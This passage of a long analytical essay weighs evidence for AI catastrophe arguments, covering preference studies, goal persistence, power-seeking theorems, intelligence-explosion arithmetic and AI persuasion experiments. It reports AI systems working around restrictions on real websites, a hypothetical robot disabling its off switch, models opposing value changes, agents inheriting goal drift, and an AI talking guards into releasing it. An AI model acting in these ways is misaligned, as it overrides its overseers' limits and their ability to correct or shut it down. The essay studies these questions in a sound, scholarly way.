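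Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate anything. They first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In some prompts, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked highly if its entry won. In others, the sponsor would fund one it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the entries without seeing the prompts. The researchers tested other changes to the prompt in the same way:

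| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning brings about a preferred outcome | Winning brings about a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to do excellent work | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or similar) | "You are a skilled essayist" (or similar) | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The promise of preferred outcomes did not reliably change how well the models worked. They could evidently do better, since a plea improved their work, and they paid some attention to the stakes, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful. A model might treat a promise from an imaginary sponsor as fiction, so its preferences may still matter in other settings, but the experiment shows that consistent answers to questions about preferences are weak evidence of a goal that drives behavior. *Can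 Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their actions much better than the preferences the models state.

Researchers can also look for goals inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model navigate mazes drawn in text. They could decode a rough map of the maze and several planned moves from the network's internal activity. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded map and moves, but that doesn't prove that it relied on this information.

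When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key on 17 percent of its trips, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. The model could evidently pursue an intermediate goal, but objects that merely looked like goals distracted it.

### Keeping a goal over long tasks

A takeover would require a machine to pursue an outcome for months or years. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a simple test of persistence, collecting a set number of distinct valid items from a software repository. Agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks. At 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. They were able to find each item, but they lost track of their progress or stopped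 too early.

Agents can also pick up a change of goal from other agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models ran a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

The models in both studies have since been replaced, and newer ones may persist for longer. There is also evidence that models will work around obstacles that people set on purpose. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases because it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

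Machines already pursue goals through many steps, and engineers know how to build them to do so by giving a model a plan, a memory and repeated feedback on its results. How far this ability extends is in dispute. No machine has yet steered toward an outcome for years against human opposition, and in tests so far, persistence varies a good deal with the task. Companies have a strong commercial reason to improve persistence, because customers want to hand over whole projects. However, Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. The same preference may limit how single-mindedly companies want the machines they sell to pursue goals.

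### What coherence theorems prove

Some proponents expect machines to become more single-minded as they improve, regardless of what customers want. They cite *coherence theorems*, which connect consistent preferences with maximizing a utility function.

Suppose an agent will always pay a cent to swap a pear for an orange, an orange for an apple, or an apple for a pear. After three trades it has its pear back and is three cents poorer, and a trader could repeat this until it was broke. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function:

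- It can compare any two options.
- Its preferences contain no cycles.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that offers A to the same gamble with B in its place.

The theorem doesn't show that any real machine meets its conditions. A machine can also avoid being exploited without meeting them. For example, the fruit trader's victim could refuse any trade that would leave it worse off than it was earlier.

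The theorem also places no limit on what the utility function rewards. A robot that only twitches is maximizing a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. We therefore cannot predict whether a machine will seek power just from knowing that it maximizes *some* utility function. We also need to know something about its goals.

Finally, the theorem does not describe how an inconsistent system changes over time. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. That makes bananas, oranges and pears equal, but the agent still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so it is as inconsistent as before. Tarsney is also skeptical that training will weed out every agent open to sure losses. There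 may be some pressure toward consistency, but its strength depends on the system and has to be measured.

### Why many goals might favor power

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, a claim known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An agent that wants to make paperclips and an agent that wants to cure cancer will both do better if they stay in operation, keep their present goals, acquire resources and improve their thinking. Tarsney suggests that most of these aims are forms of power, meaning the ability to get what one wants.

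Thorstad objects that the thesis conflates three claims: that power may be useful for many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The second doesn't imply the third either, since most people who pursue money or influence don't want to rule the world.

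An agent's time horizon also affects whether it has reason to seek power. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources. Reinforcement learning often *discounts* later rewards, multiplying them by a fixed fraction for each step of delay. If the fraction is a half, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, and a long campaign to gain power would rarely be worthwhile. If the fraction is 0.999, the same reward keeps 99 percent of its value.

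### A theorem about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis. They studied agents that always act to get the most reward possible in a world with a finite number of states.

An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward might end up in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen, or in the garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the best plan avoids shutdown. If there were 99 states besides "off", the best plan would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of the possible assignments.

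The general theorem covers a choice between two separate sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabeled. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller. Since a machine can usually do more while it is running, "most" reward functions in this sense favor staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor avoiding the ghosts, even though they may have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

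Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of the world, and that designers don't choose rewards at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) addresses the first limitation by extending a version of the result to nearly optimal agents. The step that matters most for catastrophe, that such agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense, is a conjecture in the original paper.

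Thorstad shows how much the theorem depends on counting states. Suppose we replace "off" with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the rest of the world has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 99.8 percent of arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to go there. Either the danger is absurdly easy to fix, or counting arrangements is a poor way to predict what agents will do. Thorstad leans toward the second answer, which is better because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike.

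He also doubts that shuffled rewards describe goals an agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly criticizes arguments from the vast number of possible minds. Creationists calculate that a working protein could never form by chance, but they leave out natural selection. The arguments about possible minds likewise leave out how developers build AI. Developers don't pick minds at random, but start from human writing and earlier systems and keep what works.

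This is a good reason not to convert a count of bad goals into a probability of disaster. It doesn't show that training produces good goals, and Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster. Thorstad is more reassured by how well language models understand morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused for the right reasons. But its answer is a stated preference, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to put little weight on stated preferences, whether comforting or alarming. The same caution applies to Mazeika and colleagues' findings that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power but were also more opposed to having their values changed.

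These objections don't defeat Russell's coffee robot argument, because it doesn't depend on counting possible goals. A robot with one ordinary goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch if it can do so and nothing else it values outweighs the gain. Power-seeking therefore has a known mechanism and conflicts with no theorem. Whether trained machines will seek power on a catastrophic scale remains open, since it depends on how strong their goals are, how far ahead they plan and what else they value.

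The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that agents with unknown goals may lean toward keeping their options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts this would lead them to disempower people, since a world without active humans offers fewer options of some kinds. Tarsney defends more of the original thesis, arguing that power is useful for most goals. But he says we often can't tell which of two options, such as gaining money or gaining information, gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants.

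That difficulty shrinks as the power an agent could gain approaches total control. If one option would let the agent bring about any outcome it wanted, no other option could serve its goal better, whatever that goal was. The thesis therefore predicts little about a machine that can gain only a small advantage, and more about one with a good chance of controlling everything. Whether any machine will have that chance depends partly on how quickly its abilities pull ahead of everyone else's.

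## Whether rapid capability gain breaks with the record of technology

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect one machine to get far ahead. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and these could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

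His argument shows that improvement could continue, but not how quickly. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) points out that a machine could improve itself forever and never double its original ability. This would happen if the first redesign added 50 percent of the original ability, the next 25 percent, the next 12.5 percent, and so on.

People also mean different things by rapid growth. An ability that keeps doubling every six months is making a *fast* gain. If the doublings take six months, then five, then four, the gain is *accelerating*. A *sudden jump* is when one new system does what the earlier trend would have taken many years to do. Good argued that gains would accelerate. Foom would look like a jump, but the catastrophe argument requires only a gain that outpaces laws and safeguards.

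### How rare jumps are

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2020) looks for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It counts an advance as a discontinuity if it delivered at least ten years of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single step. Ten events delivered more than a hundred years of progress at once and had a clear earlier trend for comparison. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

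The first nuclear weapons were among the ten jumps. In energy per kilogram of explosive, they amounted to about seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate. But the team found no clear jump in energy per dollar, so whether a technology jumped can depend on the measure.

About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, but this overstates how common jumps are because the team looked for trends that were likely to have them. The trends averaged about one large jump per thousand years of data. A jump in AI next year would therefore be surprising without some special reason to expect one, although other technologies have had such jumps.

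The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that one project could leap ahead of everyone else. He thinks ability consists mostly of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which firms improve a little at a time and copy from one another. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans have gone to the Moon, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference. This example is weakened by the fact that humans needed thousands of generations of accumulated culture to get to the Moon, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

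### Ideas get harder to find

A stronger objection to Good is that research runs into diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but sustaining that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers. Across the US economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

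Science already improves itself, because it produces instruments and computers that help scientists, but Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argues that exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress. Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), adds that ability can grow much more slowly than the things engineers improve. For instance, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of rating points to chess programs. He concludes that decades of accelerating growth would be an extraordinary prediction, and that proponents have not produced strong enough evidence for it.

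Economic growth has been steady too. US output per person has risen by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s. Electrification, the car and the computer all spread during that period, and none of them caused explosive growth.

None of these regularities is a law of nature. Unlike the conservation of energy, 2 percent growth depends on people continuing to do certain things, such as training more researchers every decade. It is reasonable to trust such a trend when its causes are likely to continue and the forecast covers a short period compared with the record, but less reasonable when the forecast is about what happens if one of its main causes changes.

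Hanson himself showed how much the choice of period matters. In a 2000 paper on long-term growth, he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 200,000 years among foragers and every thousand years or so among farmers. It now doubles about every 15 years. He calculated that if a third transition resembled the first two, the economy would soon double in weeks or months. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the early figures are rough, but they do show that the steady 2 percent growth comes from a single era, in which people did all the research. Proponents of rapid gain predict that people will no longer do all of it, so their claim lacks a precedent but doesn't contradict any established finding.

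### The arithmetic of a software feedback loop

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories and robots that make more chips. Improving software could be the fastest of the three, because nobody has to build new hardware before using a better program.

Whether that loop speeds up depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling in efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI work.

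Suppose *r* is 1 and researchers have put in 100 years of work so far. The next doubling requires a total of 200 years, or 100 more, and the one after that requires a total of 400, or 200 more. If the number of researchers stayed the same, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. But if AI does the research, the first doubling lets the same chips do twice as much research per month, so the second doubling takes as long as the first even though it requires twice the work. The doublings then arrive at a constant rate.

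For other values of *r*, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling, so the extra work grows by that factor each time. The speed of research still doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| *r* | Work, compared with the last doubling | Time, compared with the last doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
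|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 31 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

In the last row, any number of doublings takes less than three and a half years in total. Software efficiency can't become infinite, so *r* must eventually fall, though physics seems to leave a lot of room before then.

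The table also shows why falling research productivity doesn't refute Good's argument. Each doubling takes more work than the last in every row, but progress still accelerates in the rows where the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues fall on both sides of the threshold. Chip density grew by roughly 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. That makes *r* about 5 for one of the best-known examples of diminishing returns. Chip progress did not become explosive, because denser chips did not replace the engineers. For the economy as a whole, their figures imply an *r* of about 0.3.

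Estimates of *r* for AI software are close to 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) gives about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

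Those probabilities rest on a good deal of judgment. The loop's mechanism is known, but nobody has measured *r* precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 1, which determines whether progress accelerates or fades.

### What experiments do to the loop

The formula assumes that research speeds up in step with the software. But AI researchers need computing time to test their ideas, and better software can't supply unlimited amounts of it. Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that gives equal weight to labor and computing for experiments. In that model, four times as much labor with the same computing makes research only twice as fast.

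Under that assumption, a doubling of software speeds up research by a factor of about 1.41 instead of 2. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With Forethought's median of 1.2, each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the one before. Published estimates of *r* may also be too high for this purpose, because some of the past progress came from researchers having more computing power every year.

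The bottleneck could be even tighter. If half the time in every project is spent waiting for experiments, and nothing can shorten the wait, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. But more efficient software reduces the computing power many experiments need, and better researchers need fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how easily extra labor could substitute for computing power. Under one set of assumptions, it could do so easily. Assuming that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, it hardly could. The data couldn't show which assumption was right.

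### Task length

Walsh argued in 2016 that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Programs had become much better at recognizing speech, he noted, but this had not improved deep learning itself, and people still had to do that. This was accurate at the time, but AI systems now do part of the research, and several groups are measuring the result.

The best-known measure comes from the evaluation group METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models try the same tasks. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Models usually finish much faster than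 people, so this is not how long GPT-5 works. It also does not mean that GPT-5 can do anything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are unusually tidy and can be scored automatically.

In the first version of the data, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period and 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

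This is strong evidence of a fast gain and decent evidence of acceleration, since the doubling time has roughly halved. It doesn't show that the doubling time will keep shrinking. When METR compared curves using AI models released up to March 2025, an exponential with a constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

The measurements also have known faults. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about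 the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

The same data can be used to test for jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and already thought that forecast was much too low. At the long-run pace of 196 days per doubling, a rise from 5 hours to 12 takes about eight months, so the new model was less than six months ahead of that pace. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would be only about two years of progress, and AI Impacts required ten years to count a jump.

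The latest METR tests included work that is harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a prominent skeptic of rapid change, was not surprised. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and a computer can't check a choice of research direction that way. If models' judgment about research lags far behind their skill at checkable tasks, people will remain a bottleneck in AI research.

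### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying whether its models were improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's own index of model ability has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speedup in the next year.

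Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, worked backward from the result. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so doubling the overall pace means that software is improving two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. If acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI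 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report in much the same way. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself repeatedly.)

Her arithmetic also supports the skeptics to some extent. If ten times the labor only doubles the pace, experiments and diminishing returns are absorbing most of the benefit. A doubled pace also doesn't show whether *r* is above or below 1, because a large new supply of researchers would speed things up at first in either case. If *r* is below 1, the pace would slow again as the remaining ideas became harder to find, but one year of data is too little to show that.

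### Choosing better experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, it matters whether AI can learn more from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this with eight open-ended AI research problems. A model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

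A model has a *compute multiplier* of 2 if it needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score the expert reached in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

That is the clearest sign of acceleration in this evidence, and it concerns what was supposed to hold the loop back. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, ignoring how quickly each model reached them. On that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final results have kept improving at the old rate. Walsh had warned that the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale chosen, and these experiments show acceleration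 on one reasonable scale but not on another.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. They classified 540 of the models' official solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found only components that already existed in the literature. The human experts did not invent anything in their solutions either, so this doesn't separate models from people, but progress may slow once researchers have used up combinations of known methods. The test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. With the scoring rule hidden on four of the problems, as it often is in real research, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure.

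Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into an economic model of self-improving AI by Cunningham and colleagues. In a laboratory where AI ran every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself if the payoff from better researchers was above about 0.21 on the model's scale. Existing estimates of that payoff run from 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The results, like the estimates of *r*, are near the threshold.

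### Why the economy has barely changed

If machines are becoming so capable, one might expect national statistics to show it. Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, looked for this in November in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He estimates that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. Those effects come from spending. He calls the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

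*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also concludes that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, half the rate of the boom from 1995 to 2004. 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) reports Furman's forecast that this growth will rise to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

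*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes a more optimistic view, in which firms first lose time learning to use a new technology and only later gain from it. Furman accepts part of this. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, while most have hardly started. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, which Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year through the 2020s. Furman's figure since the end of 2019 is 2.1 percent, but he doesn't attribute most of that to AI.

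Slow growth fits the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Electricity took about forty years to transform factories because owners gained little until they redesigned the buildings and the work around it. On this view, a model can improve enormously in a laboratory while hospitals and banks change at their usual pace.

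The economic evidence counts against the claim that AI has already transformed production, and it gives some support to the view that adoption is slow. It is a poor test of the software loop, because a few thousand people at a handful of companies could double the pace of AI research without visibly changing the output of a country with more than 300 million people. Productivity figures would also lag well behind, since a firm has to buy a model and reorganize around it before producing more.

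Slow adoption would also protect people only from dangers that depend on widespread use. A model that can break into computers is dangerous as soon as someone runs it, even if the average firm hasn't learned to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect legislatures and safety regulators, among other institutions, to change slowly. If AI ability keeps doubling every few months while these institutions take years to respond, the weak version of the claim is true even if *r* is below 1 and no jump ever occurs.

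## Whether superhuman persuasion has evidence or a mechanism

A program without a body can still act in the world if it gets people to act for it. Many catastrophe stories include such a stage, in which an AI convinces humans to do things it cannot yet do itself, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out. How persuasive the machine would have to be depends on the story. There are three versions of the claim:

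- **Conversation:** in one conversation, a machine changes people's minds more than a typical person would.
- **Campaign:** across a whole population, a machine changes more minds than the best human campaign.
- **Mind control:** a machine can get nearly anyone to do nearly anything.

Few arguments for AI catastrophe require mind control. One exception is the scenario in which an AI sealed off from the world can talk any guard into letting it out. Campaign-style persuasion matters in scenarios where AI gains power openly, for example by turning voters against regulation.

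Most other scenarios require only a small number of helpers. Suppose one person in a thousand would do a questionable favor for a stranger online. A machine that wrote to 100,000 people would find about 100 helpers, even if it were no more persuasive than an ordinary swindler. It might not need to persuade anyone if it could steal a password or pay a contractor who didn't know who the client was.

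### One conversation

For the 2024 paper *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they gave. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent. Retraction Watch reported that *Science*, which had published the paper, later issued an expression of concern over inconsistencies in the data. Corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 give about the same result.

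Other researchers studied political persuasion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had each participant debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and party. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before national elections in three countries. The American effect in the table below comes from Petrova's *AI can change political opinions* (2025).

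The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It compared leading models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Points in the table are on a 100-point scale of agreement or support.

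| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect right afterward | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2,044 conspiracy believers | AI chat about something else | Belief down about 20% | Still present after two months |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | 900 people | Debates between two people | GPT-4 with personal information did better 64% of the time, ignoring ties; without it, no clear difference | Not measured |
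| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of the effect left after a month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Voters in the US, Canada and Poland | Chatbots arguing for opposing candidates | Nearly 4 points in the US | About a third left after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 people | AI chat about a neutral topic | AI 13 points, debaters 8, canvassers 7, ordinary people 5 | After 5 to 10 months, AI 1.9 points, humans 0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |

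The claim that AI can be more persuasive than people in conversation therefore now has experimental evidence. In the 2026 study, the AI was also more persuasive than people chosen for their skill, and none of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the average AI.

These experiments don't show that AI is better than every human persuader. All the conversations were in text, between strangers, with paid participants, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, ranks top diplomats and politicians above the typical professional, and nobody has tested AI against them at their own work. The claim that AI out-persuades experts would weaken if experts matched it in speech or with prepared material. To overturn the claim that it out-persuades typical people, several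 independent teams would have to repeat these experiments and find no advantage for AI.

### Why the machines win

The best-supported explanation for AI's persuasive advantage is that it gives people more claims per minute than a human can. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg's team then limited the AI to human length and speed, and gave the debaters another eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. With these changes, the debaters were as persuasive as the AI.

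At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and at human speed about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far they moved opinions. Slowing the AI also gave people more time to argue back, so comparing the two speeds doesn't by itself prove that the extra claims made the AI more persuasive. But the 2025 study randomly varied the models' instructions, and models told to supply facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

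Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less, adding less than half a point in the 2025 study. Salvi and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it, but their *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. There is little sign, then, that today's models persuade by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses. However, the models in these studies knew only a few facts about each person, and a model with years of someone's private messages might do better.

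In the 2025 study, models were less accurate when they made more claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth. Accuracy falls because a model that has to make more and more claims runs out of accurate ones.

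But people in the 2026 study were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought they had been lied to. This weakens the argument in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that persuasion by evidence is limited to what someone can reasonably claim about reality.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested that limit more directly. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1, and the difference in size was not significant. About a quarter of its claims in favor of the conspiracies were plainly false. When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments,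 it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but debunked them about as well as before. The need for evidence therefore limits an honest persuader much more than one that invents evidence.

### From opinions to actions

An AI that needs people's help has to change what they do, and changing their opinions may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

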